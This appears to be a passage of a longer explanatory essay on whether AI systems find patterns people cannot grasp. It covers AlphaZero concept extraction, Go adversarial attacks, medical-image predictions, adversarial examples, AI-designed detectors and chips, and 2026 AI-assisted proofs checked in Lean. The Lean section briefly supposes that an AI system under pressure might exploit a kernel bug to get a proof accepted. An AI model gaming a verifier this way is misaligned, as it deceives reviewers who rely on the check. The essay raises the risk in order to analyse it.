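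Although AlphaZero examined fewer positions than Stockfish, it did not necessarily do less computation. Stockfish scored each position with a fairly simple formula, while AlphaZero put each one through a network that needed, on a rough count, more than a billion multiplications. Training used even more computation. AlphaZero played 44 million games against itself on 5,000 specialised chips for nine hours, which would have taken a single chip about five years.

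Later chess networks can play very well without looking ahead. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), researchers at Google DeepMind trained a network to imitate Stockfish's evaluations. It scores each legal move in the current position and plays the highest-scoring one. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reports that the network has 270 million weights and a rating of 2895 in fast games on the website Lichess. That is grandmaster level, though only against human opponents, and the network is still weaker than Stockfish.

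*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that a network from the open-source project Leela Chess Zero also reaches grandmaster level when it just plays the first move it suggests. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes another that can recognise a fortress, a defensive set-up that the opponent can never break down, even with more pieces. A program that relies on search may try millions of ways to attack a fortress without recognising that none will ever work.

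All of these networks learned from search. The DeepMind network trained on about 15 billion of Stockfish's evaluations, each of which took a twentieth of a second, or about 24 years of computing time in total. Leela's networks trained on games that the program played using search. So a player can replace speed with judgement during a game, but these networks got their judgement from a huge amount of fast calculation beforehand, and its quality may partly depend on that speed.

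People need far less practice than AlphaZero. Someone who played ten games a day for fifty years would play about 180,000, and AlphaZero played about 240 times as many in nine hours. Its judgement became better than any grandmaster's, but grandmasters seem to learn more from each game.

The best programs combine both advantages. Stockfish now uses a neural network to help judge positions (*Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025)), and it still searches. It was rated 3652 on an April 2026 list, ahead of Leela at 3444.

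### Taking concepts out of AlphaZero

AlphaZero might play chess using ideas that human players don't have. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to find such ideas in its network and teach them to people (*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, 2023 preprint, later published in *PNAS*).

They assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the network's activation space, like the "French" direction in a language model. To find one, they took a position and compared AlphaZero's preferred line of play with worse lines from its search. Suppose the network had only three numbers for each position. Two successive positions in the preferred line give (2, 1, 4) and (1, 3, 5), while the corresponding positions in a worse line give (2, 3, 1) and (3, 3, 2). The direction (0, 0, 1) scores the preferred line at 4 and 5 and the worse one at 1 and 2. It may represent whatever the preferred line has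 more of, such as space for the pieces. The layer they used most in the real network has 16,384 numbers. They looked for a direction that separated the lines at every step while using as few of those numbers as possible.

They tested the method on concepts that people had already labelled. For themes from a standard set of strategy puzzles, the directions they found gave the right ordering in 92% of new cases. Pushing AlphaZero's activations along one of these directions could also make it better at puzzles on that theme.

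To find concepts that AlphaZero had learned late, the researchers used only positions where two strong versions of it chose different moves. They then put each candidate concept through two filters.

The first filter tested whether another network could learn the concept. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the teacher in less than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. The researchers trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. In the examples they show, it improved much more than when it trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

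The second filter measured novelty. Schut and colleagues fed the network 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games. In the main layer, activations varied in 8,269 independent directions for AlphaZero's positions and 7,857 for the human ones, although the positions themselves were about equally varied. The researchers then tried to rebuild each concept from the main directions in each set, and kept it only if the directions from AlphaZero's games always rebuilt it more accurately. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

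This is a rather indirect measure of what people know. It compares how AlphaZero's network represents two sets of games, and a grandmaster may understand an idea that rarely comes up in human games.

### Four grandmasters go back to school

The students were Vladimir Kramnik, Hou Yifan, Maxime Vachier-Lagrave and Dommaraju Gukesh. They first solved puzzles based on three or four of the concepts, four per concept. They then studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for the same puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The preprint does not identify each player's score.

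| Grandmaster | Before study | After study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% (0 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 2 | 33% (4 of 12) | 58% (7 of 12) |
| 3 | 25% (3 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 4 | 38% (6 of 16) | 44% (7 of 16) |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a good square. AlphaZero first moved it elsewhere, tempting Black to chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated it to that square. The apparently wasted move was useful because the pawn's advance weakened the protection around Black's king. In one possible continuation, White could then give up the queen, the most valuable piece, for a knight and a bishop, and calmly continue developing the other pieces. The same sacrifice would have lost if the pawn had not advanced. The grandmaster called AlphaZero's idea "clever", and his or her score on this concept rose from zero out of four to two out of four.

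Chess players already knew about provoking pawns and sacrificing queens, but AlphaZero combined these ideas in new ways and used them in new situations. Schut and colleagues suggest that human players learn rules of thumb, such as getting the king to safety early, which affect what they consider in a position. AlphaZero taught itself, and it gives less weight to the value of the pieces than to space and activity.

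The improvement is encouraging, but the study is small. Together, the four grandmasters went from 13 to 24 correct answers out of 52, and the fourth improved by only one puzzle. There was no control group, so the later puzzles may have been easier, or the players may have got used to guessing what AlphaZero would do. The researchers had compared the student network with one that studied random positions from AlphaZero's games. A similar comparison for grandmasters would have shown whether the concepts made the difference. On the other hand, the scoring may have been too strict, since players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose another. They also had limited time to study.

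The method can also detect only concepts that correspond to single directions, so it may miss some of AlphaZero's concepts. For example, the network that added on a clock with 113 hours stored each number as a position on several circles, which no single direction captures.

The preprint's abstract describes AlphaZero's extra knowledge as "ultimately not beyond human grasp". The experiment supports this for some of the concepts that survived the filters, but could not have shown it for all of AlphaZero's knowledge. The first filter might have removed concepts that were very hard to teach, along with many that were already familiar or applied to only one position. A grandmaster also had trouble with one concept that survived, about accepting fewer pieces in return for space. The player found the right move in one puzzle before studying the concept and missed the right move in another afterwards.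 Schut and colleagues think this player may have needed more examples. That is a reasonable guess, but someone could give the same explanation for a concept that no human would ever learn.

### What Go players learned

Go offers a much larger sample. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, all from the first 60 moves of each game. For every move, the Go program KataGo estimated the player's chance of winning after that move and after the move KataGo would have chosen. If the chance was 52% after the player's move and 55% after KataGo's, the player's move lost 3 points and scored 97 out of 100.

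The quality of human Go moves had changed little in 66 years, but it rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of other strong programs in 2017. Players also began to play new sequences of moves earlier in the game. Before 2016, the point where a game first differed from every recorded one had been coming later and later as the records grew.

These new moves also got better. Before the programs arrived, the first new move in a game was on average about 0.6 points worse than other moves. Afterwards it was about 0.1 points worse, even though the other moves had also improved by 0.6 points.

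Memorising the programs' moves can't be the whole explanation for players' improvement. Shin and colleagues found that the moves that differed from KataGo's choice, about 60% of human moves, also improved. So did moves 21 to 50, by which stage 99% of games had become unique, and replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's recommendations. The researchers leave open whether new ideas caused the improvement, or whether players got better for some other reason and also became more adventurous.

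KataGo's developer thinks the main benefit is probably quick and reliable feedback on mistakes, rather than any big change of strategy. He also points out that a small advantage in the opening matters less between humans, because so much can go wrong later. TuesdayBornWhale (2025), a competitive player, argues in *Can superhuman AI help us improve?* that the study's own data suggest AI has had minimal impact on human performance. But each player makes thirty of the first sixty moves, so an average gain of 0.6 points per move could add up to about 18 points over the opening, at least by KataGo's estimate of how the game would continue.

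### A danger that amateurs can see

Beginners at Go learn in their first lesson that a group of stones stays on the board as long as it touches at least one empty point. If the opponent fills the last of these points, the whole group comes off.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program trained to beat the Go program KataGo. The attacking program lets KataGo build a ring of stones around one of the attacker's groups, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it, and loses a large number of stones at once. The attack worked even when KataGo's search made ten million visits to positions per move. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned to use the attack without a computer's help and convincingly beat several superhuman programs.

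KataGo judged most positions far better than any human, but it judged these rings worse than an amateur would. More search did not make up for this, much as extra speed did not give the fast worker at the chessboard the idea of looking at the colours. People needed a machine's help to discover the weakness, but could then easily understand and use it.

KataGo's developers tried to fix the fault by adding examples of such attacks to its training. According to *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), researchers then trained a new attacker that used a larger, oblong ring and won 56% of its games, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. They say humans can easily deal with all the shapes inside these rings. A person who has lost one ring of stones can count the empty points around the next one, whatever its shape.

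## Do machines find patterns and designs that people cannot see?

Chess and Go players can see everything on the board, even when they misjudge it. Specialists looked at medical images for years without noticing information that neural networks have since used. Engineers can see every part of some machine-made designs without understanding why the whole works.

### Sex from a photograph of the eye

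Eye doctors photograph the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, to look for disease. The picture shows branching blood vessels, the optic disc (a pale patch where the optic nerve leaves the eye) and the fovea (a small pit that gives the sharpest vision). Eye doctors don't learn to tell a man's retina from a woman's, and some who were tested did no better than chance.

In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (2017), Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues trained a neural network on retinal photographs from 284,335 patients. When given photographs from a man and a woman picked at random from patients it had not seen, the network rated the man's as more likely to be male about 97% of the time (an AUC of 0.97, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). It also estimated age with an average error of 3.3 years, compared with 7.1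 years for guessing the average age for everyone.

Maps of the regions that most affected the answer mainly highlighted the optic disc. Such maps don't show which features within a region matter, and ophthalmologists came up with theories ranging from the thickness of the optic nerve to traces of mascara.

Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) tested some of these theories in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, using a network they trained themselves, which was right 82.9% of the time. In women, each cell switches off one of its two X chromosomes at random, which might leave a patchwork in the retina. If the network relied on this patchwork, it should mistake women with Turner syndrome, who have only one X chromosome, for men. It classified 33 of 36 as female, so the researchers rejected the idea. Next they covered small areas of the photographs with grey squares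 to see which areas affected the network's answer. The area around the optic disc mattered most. After looking at hundreds of photographs, the researchers noticed that the vessels there tend to fan out more widely in men.

They explained this cue in an online quiz, which 210 people completed. After 50 practice images, people averaged 54% on the test, and the best scored around 70%. Dieck and colleagues concluded that the network must use further features that are "unknown or even unconceivable to us". The quiz is evidence that these features are unknown, but a low score after one short tutorial can't show that they are inconceivable.

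### A fifteen-minute lesson

Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues had more success in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (2023). They trained a network on photographs of healthy eyes, then altered photographs to make the network rate them as more strongly male or female. The "male" versions had thick, tube-like vessels and a sharper optic disc. From these pictures, the researchers wrote down 14 guesses about how men's and women's retinas differ. Nine held up on 100 new photographs, and five of those held up again on another 400. On average, men's retinas had a greater total length of vessels, more branches, more branching points, more of the upper outer quarter covered by vessels, and a darker ring around the optic disc.

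These differences are small. Men averaged 351 branches and women 335, but individuals of either sex typically differed from their group's average by about 60. Given one man's eye and one woman's, someone who counted the branches perfectly and always guessed that the eye with more was the man's would be right about 58% of the time.

The researchers then showed pairs of photographs to 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal images, and asked which eye belonged to a male. Participants did this before and after a lesson of about 15 minutes, which covered the cues and included 50 practice pairs with feedback.

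| Group | Before the lesson | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Ophthalmologists | 51.6% | 65.9% |
| Non-experts | 52.0% | 66.2% |

Since everyone had the same lesson, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the cues and how much from practice. People did better than they could have by counting branches alone, so they may have combined several cues or learned others from the feedback.

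The AUC measures how often a network would choose the male eye from a pair, so we can compare these scores with the networks'. The network that supplied the cues scored 73% on photographs from one source and 66% on another, so people had roughly matched it within a quarter of an hour. But Poplin's network, which learned from about 540 times as many images, scored 97%, and nobody has taught people to come close to that score.

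Some of the missing information may be in the fovea, which none of the five cues involves. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* describes another network that identified sex correctly in 85.4% of healthy eyes from an outside hospital, but in only 69.4% of eyes with a diseased fovea. There may also be dozens of weak cues that people might be able to learn individually but not weigh all at once.

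### Race from X-rays

Researchers have been less able to explain a similar result for X-rays. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays, which radiologists generally believe is almost impossible. The networks' AUC was between 0.91 and 0.99, and they still did well on chest X-rays from hospitals that supplied no training images.

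The researchers first checked whether other facts about the patients could explain the result.

| Information used | AUC |
|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 0.94–0.99 |
| Chest X-ray with the brightness of bone removed | 0.94–0.96 |
| Body-mass index alone | 0.52–0.55 |
| Diagnoses alone | 0.57–0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.64–0.65 |

Gichoya and colleagues then damaged the images. The networks still did well when a filter had removed everything except fine detail and the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the images were X-rays. Networks also beat chance on images shrunk to 16 pixels (4 × 4). In most cases, they did almost as well with a ninth of the image as with all of it. The team could not trace the ability to any region, level of detail or known physical difference.

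This doesn't mean that the networks have a concept of race that we lack. If many small differences are spread over the whole image, tests that remove one at a time will keep failing because the others remain. Some of these differences may have little to do with anatomy. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that networks could predict age and sex well from heart ultrasounds, but race less well, and less reliably at other institutions. The race predictions seemed to depend on other characteristics that differed between racial groups. Gichoya and colleagues tested for several such shortcuts, including differences between scanners and hospitals, but none was enough to explain their results.

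### Photographs with the wrong labels

Information spread thinly over an image may also explain a strange weakness of networks. An attacker can make a network call a cat a dog by changing a photograph's pixels so slightly that people see no difference. Researchers call the altered photograph an adversarial example. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argued that the network was responding to real information, whereas many researchers had thought of the mistake as a kind of malfunction.

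A simplified example shows how this could happen. Suppose photographs have 10,000 pixels, and a faint pattern makes some pixels lighter and others darker. In photographs of cats, each pixel shifts by an average of 0.1 shades in the direction of the pattern, and in photographs of dogs by 0.1 shades the other way. Pixels also vary randomly by about 5 shades, so nobody can see the pattern. But a network can add up the shifts over all the pixels, counting those that follow the pattern as positive and the rest as negative. The total will average 1,000 for cats and −1,000 for dogs, with a random variation of about 5 × √10,000 = 500. The sign of the total will identify the right animal about 98% of the time.

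Now an attacker changes every pixel in a photograph of a cat by one shade, against the pattern. The total drops by 10,000, far into the range that means "dog", while the cat looks the same to us.

Ilyas and colleagues call a feature useful if it correlates with the correct label on average, and robust if it still does after an attacker makes the most damaging small change allowed to each image. The faint pattern is useful but not robust, while a cat's ears are both, since no tiny change to the pixels will remove them. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any useful feature, whether or not people can see it.

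To test whether networks learn features like this, the researchers slightly altered each photograph in a labelled set so that an existing network would put it in a different category. They then changed the labels to match, so a dog that the network now classified as a cat was labelled "cat". To a person, the new collection looked like ordinary photographs with the wrong labels.

They trained a new network on this collection, and it did well when tested on normal photographs with the right labels. Only the invisible change linked the altered dog to the label "cat", so the new network must have learned something from such changes that also applied to real cats. In one version of the experiment, every image in a category got the same wrong label, so a network that relied on visible features would have learned to call real dogs "cats". *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) points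 out that networks could still learn the invisible features in this version.

The result is hard to explain away, but its meaning is open to dispute. The test photographs came from the same collection as the originals, so some of the features might reflect how people gathered or processed the pictures, rather than anything about cats. Preetum Nakkiran also constructed adversarial examples that contain no useful features, and a new network trained on them learns nothing that carries over to normal photographs. Ilyas and colleagues accept this, and claim only that useful features invisible to people are one reason adversarial examples fool networks.

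People may be able to see some of what networks respond to. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) discusses an experiment in which people guessed what label a computer would give to adversarial images, and did better than chance on most of the images. This may not apply to the photographs that Ilyas and colleagues used, where the changes were almost invisible.

Researchers still use the 2019 explanation. *Ignition Phase* (2025), which proposes a faster way to train networks to resist attacks, builds on it. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* separates examples that use real features of the data from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one network. So both sides were partly right, and the dispute is now more about how common each kind is.

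### Perceiving and understanding

Many flowers have ultraviolet markings that bees can see and we can't. A suitable camera turns them into visible colours, and then they are easy to understand. The differences between men's and women's retinal vessels were a similar case. People had overlooked them, but "men's vessels have slightly more branches" is easy to understand.

The faint pattern in the cat photographs is also easy to understand, because we made it up and can say what it is. Researchers can measure the effects of features in a real network, but they often can't describe those features except in terms of the network's own numbers. The features may involve an idea we lack, or they may equally well be long lists of small correlations with no idea behind them, in which case there is nothing for a machine to understand that we don't.

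### Detectors with lasers in the wrong place

A gravitational wave stretches space in one direction while squeezing it in another. The LIGO detectors in the United States look for this by splitting a laser beam between two 4-kilometre arms at right angles. If a wave changes the lengths of the arms, the returning beams combine differently. Physicists designed this layout, but just ten mirrors and beam splitters can be arranged in more than 100 million other ways, each with its own settings to adjust.

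*Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (Krenn, Drori and Adhikari, 2023), a preprint of a paper published in 2025, describes a way to avoid trying the layouts one by one. The researchers simulated a grid of beam splitters with mirrors around each one. A mirror set to let all the light through has no effect, so changing the settings can turn the same grid into many different detectors. A three-by-three grid has up to 187 settings. The program started with thousands of versions of the grid, repeatedly adjusted the settings in whichever direction made the simulated detector more sensitive, and removed parts that made no difference. The search took about 1.5 million processor-hours, or 170 years on a single processor.

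It produced 50 designs that beat Voyager, a planned upgrade to LIGO, even after the researchers optimised Voyager's settings for each task. The best design for observing the aftermath of neutron-star collisions was about 4.1 times as sensitive as Voyager on average. A detector with 4.1 times the range covers about 69 times as much space (4.1³), so it could observe roughly 69 times as many collisions.

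Most of the designs the researchers examined had an odd arrangement of lasers. LIGO has one laser, whose light is split at the corner where the arms meet. These designs had two lasers, which shone into the arms from the side, and the light left the corner by two exits instead of one.

The researchers worked out why this helps. If the two lasers are exactly out of step, the ordinary laser light at the two exits has opposite signs, but the signal from a gravitational wave has the same sign at both. If the laser light is 1 and the signal is *s*, one exit has 1 + *s* and the other has −1 + *s*. A mirror over one exit sends its light back to join the rest. In this simplified picture the sum is 2*s*, so the laser light cancels and the signal doubles. The lasers can also be weaker, with one design using two 36-watt lasers where Voyager needs a single 152-watt laser.

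Physicists have known for two centuries that waves can cancel or reinforce each other, so the explanation requires no new concept. LIGO's designers hadn't found this use for the effect. Krenn and colleagues explained several of the best designs this way, but not all fifty. All the results come from simulations.

### Chips with random-looking shapes

Engineers from Princeton University and IIT Madras were less confident that they understood a set of radio chips designed by AI. They published the work in December 2024. Engineers usually build such chips from familiar templates, but this team used what ZME Science calls "inverse design", which starts from the properties the chip should have and works back to a layout. According to Live Science's *AI-designed chips are so weird that 'humans cannot really understand them'*, the system took hours to do work that would take people weeks.

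The resulting metal structures, such as antennas and signal splitters, looked like random blotches but often performed better than existing ones. In The Engineer's *AI confounds humans with improved chip designs*, lead researcher Kaushik Sengupta says, "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better."

Engineers can see every piece of metal in these shapes, and they know the laws of electromagnetism that determine how the currents flow. Sengupta seems to mean that nobody can say what each part is for, as they could with an ordinary antenna. His remark is also an expert's impression, not the result of a test like the one with the retinal photographs. In 2025 he began leading a $10 million follow-up project, described in Princeton University's *Princeton will lead U.S. effort to design better chips for wireless communication* (2025), but the project focuses on automating design,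 which doesn't require anyone to explain the shapes.

Engineers could try to explain one of these designs by altering it piece by piece in a simulator, much as Dieck and colleagues covered parts of the retina with grey squares. This would work if different parts of the shape had separate functions. If the effect of each part depends on all the others, as in the gardener's five-way interaction, engineers might be able to predict the effect of any change and still have no explanation shorter than the simulation itself.

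## Are the AI proofs of 2026 beyond human understanding?

A radio chip can work without anyone knowing why, but mathematicians usually want a proof to show why a statement is true, not just that it is. In 2026 AI systems proved several famous conjectures. The most famous was the Riemann Hypothesis, and computers had confirmed every step of its proof before any person had read the whole argument.

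### Proofs that nobody reads

Mathematicians have had to accept unreadable proofs before. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, that any flat map can be coloured with four colours so that neighbouring countries differ. They reduced the problem to nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries, which a computer checked one by one. Thurston later wrote that the controversy over this proof arose because people wanted to understand it, and had little to do with doubts about whether the theorem was true.

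Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture also raised doubts about correctness. After years of work, its referees said they were 99% certain that it was right, but they couldn't check all the computer calculations. Hales and a large team therefore wrote a formal proof, which a computer can check step by step, and finished it in 2014.

An even longer proof concerns colouring whole numbers red or blue. The aim is to avoid giving the same colour to three numbers that could be the sides of a right-angled triangle, such as 3, 4 and 5. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek showed that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but impossible for the numbers up to 7,825. The larger set can be coloured in 2^7,825 ways, a figure with 2,356 digits. Symmetries and other shortcuts reduced these to about a trillion cases. The full proof took up 200 terabytes, which would take more than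 six million years to read at one character a second.

Nobody can follow the computer proof of the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem from start to finish, but it may contain no underlying idea to understand. Each case is simple, and together the cases don't explain why the whole numbers from 1 to 7,824 can be split into two groups with no Pythagorean triple in either, while those from 1 to 7,825 can't.

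### What Lean checks

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one that is exhaustively checked against the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean is a programming language for writing such proofs. To prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even, you define an even number as twice a whole number. You then take two even numbers, 2*m* and 2*n*, and show that 2*m* + 2*n* = 2(*m* + *n*) by citing a rule of arithmetic that Lean already has. The kernel, a small part of Lean, checks that the rule gives this result. A long proof consists of millions of steps like this one.

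The kernel can't check whether the definitions mean what people think they mean. If you defined an even number as any multiple of 1, Lean would accept a proof that 7 is even. The kernel might also have a bug. Lean had one in 2026 that made its guarantees unsound. An AI system under pressure to get a proof accepted might exploit such a bug. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, therefore recommends several tests before trusting AI-written Lean code.

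Even a correct formal proof may explain very little. The kernel treats the key idea and the most trivial algebra in the same way, and the code need not show which is which. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (October 2026) welcomed AI's new skill at formal proof but warned against using it to formalise everything as fast as possible. They thought a badly done project would probably do lasting damage.

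### From unit distances to the Hodge conjecture

Most of the year's results did not start out as unreadable code. The run began on 20 May, when OpenAI announced that one of its models had found a counterexample to a conjecture about how many pairs of dots on a sheet of paper can be exactly one centimetre apart. A square grid of 100 dots, spaced a centimetre apart, has 180 such pairs, and larger grids have almost two pairs for every dot. In 1946 Paul Erdős found grids with other spacings that have slightly more pairs, and he conjectured that no arrangement could have many more. For *n* dots, he expected the number of pairs to grow more slowly than *n*^1.01, or *n* to any other fixed power above 1.

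The model found arrangements that beat one of these powers. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, this was the first time a language model had resolved a fairly famous problem. Nine mathematicians wrote up the argument, and others had adapted it within about a week. Although people had failed to find the idea for 80 years, they could evidently understand and use it.

In September OpenAI announced a result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. One of the seven Millennium problems, each with a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute, is to determine whether a smooth flow can break down in a finite time. OpenAI's agents resolved a version in which a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Hales lists this result among those with a formal proof.

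Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working on a rival proof, and in November they announced a stronger result than OpenAI's. This suggests that specialists can handle ideas of this kind. It is weaker evidence that they can understand OpenAI's own argument, because the two had started from their own work.

In October, OpenAI published hundreds of mathematics manuscripts in a single release, far more than anyone could read at once. Understanding AI counts 706 results, Mehta, in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, counts 719 manuscripts, and Xena counts 722 papers. About 45% of the papers came with Lean code. OpenAI has since retracted three of the others because of a sign error.

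One manuscript proves a case of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium problem. The conjecture is about shapes defined by polynomial equations. It says roughly that certain features of these shapes, detected with calculus, come from smaller shapes that are also defined by polynomial equations. OpenAI's result covers a highly symmetrical family called abelian varieties with complex multiplication. A specialist said he did not know whether anyone understood the proof. He may have meant only that nobody had finished working through it, since mathematicians suddenly had several hundred other manuscripts to read. There is much more evidence about how people coped with the Riemann Hypothesis.

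### What the Riemann Hypothesis claims

There are 78,498 prime numbers below a million. The usual formula for estimating this number gives an answer that is too high by 130, as plusbeauxjours' *If the Riemann Hypothesis Is Proved, What Changes?* works out. The Riemann Hypothesis limits how large such errors can be. If it is true, then for any number *x* above a few thousand the error is less than √*x* × ln *x* ÷ 8π. For a million, this gives:

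1,000 × 13.8 ÷ 25.1 ≈ 550

Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis in 1859 as a claim about the zeta function:

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + 1/4^*s* + …

When *s* is 2, the sum is about 1.645. Multiplying together the fractions *p*²/(*p*² − 1) for every prime *p*, which are 4/3, 9/8, 25/24, 49/48 and so on, gives the same number. The sum and the product agree because every whole number is a product of primes in exactly one way. Facts about the zeta function therefore translate into facts about primes.

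Riemann extended the function to complex numbers, which have two coordinates and so correspond to points on a plane. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. The hypothesis is that all these other zeros lie on the vertical line where the first coordinate is 1/2.

Each zero adds a wave to the error in the estimate of how many primes there are up to *x*. The Irish Times' *Has Michael Atiyah conquered the Everest of mathematics?* quotes the physicist Michael Berry as saying that "the primes have music in them". A zero on the line adds a wave that grows roughly like √*x*. A zero with a first coordinate of 0.9 would add one that grows roughly like *x*^0.9. When *x* is a trillion, √*x* is a million and *x*^0.9 is about 63 billion.

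Checking examples cannot settle whether a pattern holds for all numbers. The usual estimate of how many primes lie below a given number is too high at every number up to 10^19, but mathematicians have proved that it becomes too low somewhere near 1.4 × 10^316.

### How the proof works

On 20 November 2026 Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the hypothesis and a generalised version of it for Dirichlet L-functions. The generalised version covers questions such as how often primes end in 7.

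Their argument derives from a 1969 proof by Sergei Stepanov. He worked in a simpler setting, where polynomials replace whole numbers and the problem becomes counting the solutions of an equation. His method uses an extra polynomial that is zero several times over at every solution. For example, (*x* − 3)² is zero twice over at 3. A polynomial of degree 1,000 can be zero at most 1,000 times, counting repeats, so if it is zero ten times over at each solution, there are at most 100 solutions.

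You can detect repeated zeros by differentiating. The derivative of (*x* − 3)² is 2(*x* − 3), which is also zero at 3. Mathematicians didn't know how to extend this part of the method to whole numbers, because whole numbers have no derivative.

The new proof replaces repeated zeros with a long chain of operations called theta lifts. A theta function is a sum such as 1 + 2*q* + 2*q*⁴ + 2*q*⁹ + …, where the exponents are square numbers. It has many hidden symmetries, and a theta lift uses functions like it to turn one highly symmetrical function into another. Each lift in the chain takes the place of one more repetition.

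Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that, in Rubinstein's analysis, the chain helps produce objects that must be both highly divisible and fairly small. These requirements conflict. For example, a positive whole number divisible by 1,024 can't be smaller than 1,024. The conflict limits how large certain weighted sums over the primes can be.

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide, explains how the upper limit rules out zeros off the line. A zero to the right of the line would make these sums swing so widely that their high points would exceed the limit, so there are no zeros to the right. The zeta function's symmetry pairs every zero on the left of the line with one on the right, so there are none on the left either. Specialists already understood this last part of the proof well, and nearly all the difficulty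 is in proving the upper limit.

### Which ideas came from Claude

The only account of how Alpöge and Claude divided the work is Alpöge's four-page note. He takes credit for the direction, saying that he had them combine two quite different ideas that worked in a toy version of the problem and guided them to the corresponding real situation. After that, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

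Alpöge credits Claude with dozens of surprising contributions and describes one in detail. He already had the idea of chaining theta lifts, but Claude suggested how many to use. For a sum over the primes up to *X*, it proposed a chain of √*X* lifts, which means 1,000 lifts for the primes up to a million. Alpöge thought this would make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

Alpöge also admits he has little mastery of the kind of symmetrical functions used in the later parts of the proof. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he based his description of those parts on a machine-written summary and warned that it "might make zero sense". So one of the two discoverers did not fully understand the proof when he published it.

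Some caution is reasonable, since Alpöge works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and floated on the stock market in the same week. He called the timing horrible and denied any commercial motive. As an Anthropic employee he has some reason to exaggerate Claude's part, though authors in general have, if anything, more reason to exaggerate their own.

### One day to check, two weeks to read

Alpöge and Claude worked on the proof from 6 October to 16 November, according to MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026). The Lean code had about 17.4 million lines in 175,187 files. Alpöge released nothing else, because he thought it would be wrong to post a huge, unreadable document.

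His note mentioned that he had generated a proof of more than 250,000 pages to amuse himself. Its first theorem began by stating that a number other than 1/2 must be larger or smaller than 1/2. He later apologised for the joke, as International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports, but by then some newspapers had mistaken the figure for the real proof's length.

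**21 November.** *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the communities that maintain Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified the proof. Two programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem exactly matched the library's statement of the hypothesis, which experts had vetted beforehand. He therefore could not have proved a subtly different claim by choosing his own definitions. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several independent kernels accepted the proof. Two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof, as long as standard set theory is consistent.

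Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, finished another check on the same day and reported it in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). An independent kernel checked all 1,484,729 definitions and results that the main theorems depend on and found no errors. The theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms. Rubinstein also posted a 164-page draft explaining the argument in ordinary mathematical language.

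**22 November.** Rubinstein's second draft has 265 pages. It derives the Riemann Hypothesis from the upper limit on the prime sums, but its argument for that limit depends on thirteen numbered hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. Readers still have to rely on the Lean code for the missing parts.

On 25 November, Luke Sernau, Claude and some colleagues at Anthropic published a version of about 76,000 lines, 229 times shorter than the original, and a more readable one of about 300,000 lines. The figures in heise online's *Riemann hypothesis* are 113,000 and 477,000 because they include comments and blank lines. Rubinstein's check finished the next day, when six kernels accepted the shorter version.

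On 29 November, Axiom Math, a company that writes Lean code with AI agents, announced an extension to similar functions for other number systems. This version takes three published results as extra axioms, and Root.cz notes that somebody still has to confirm that these axioms match the original theorems.

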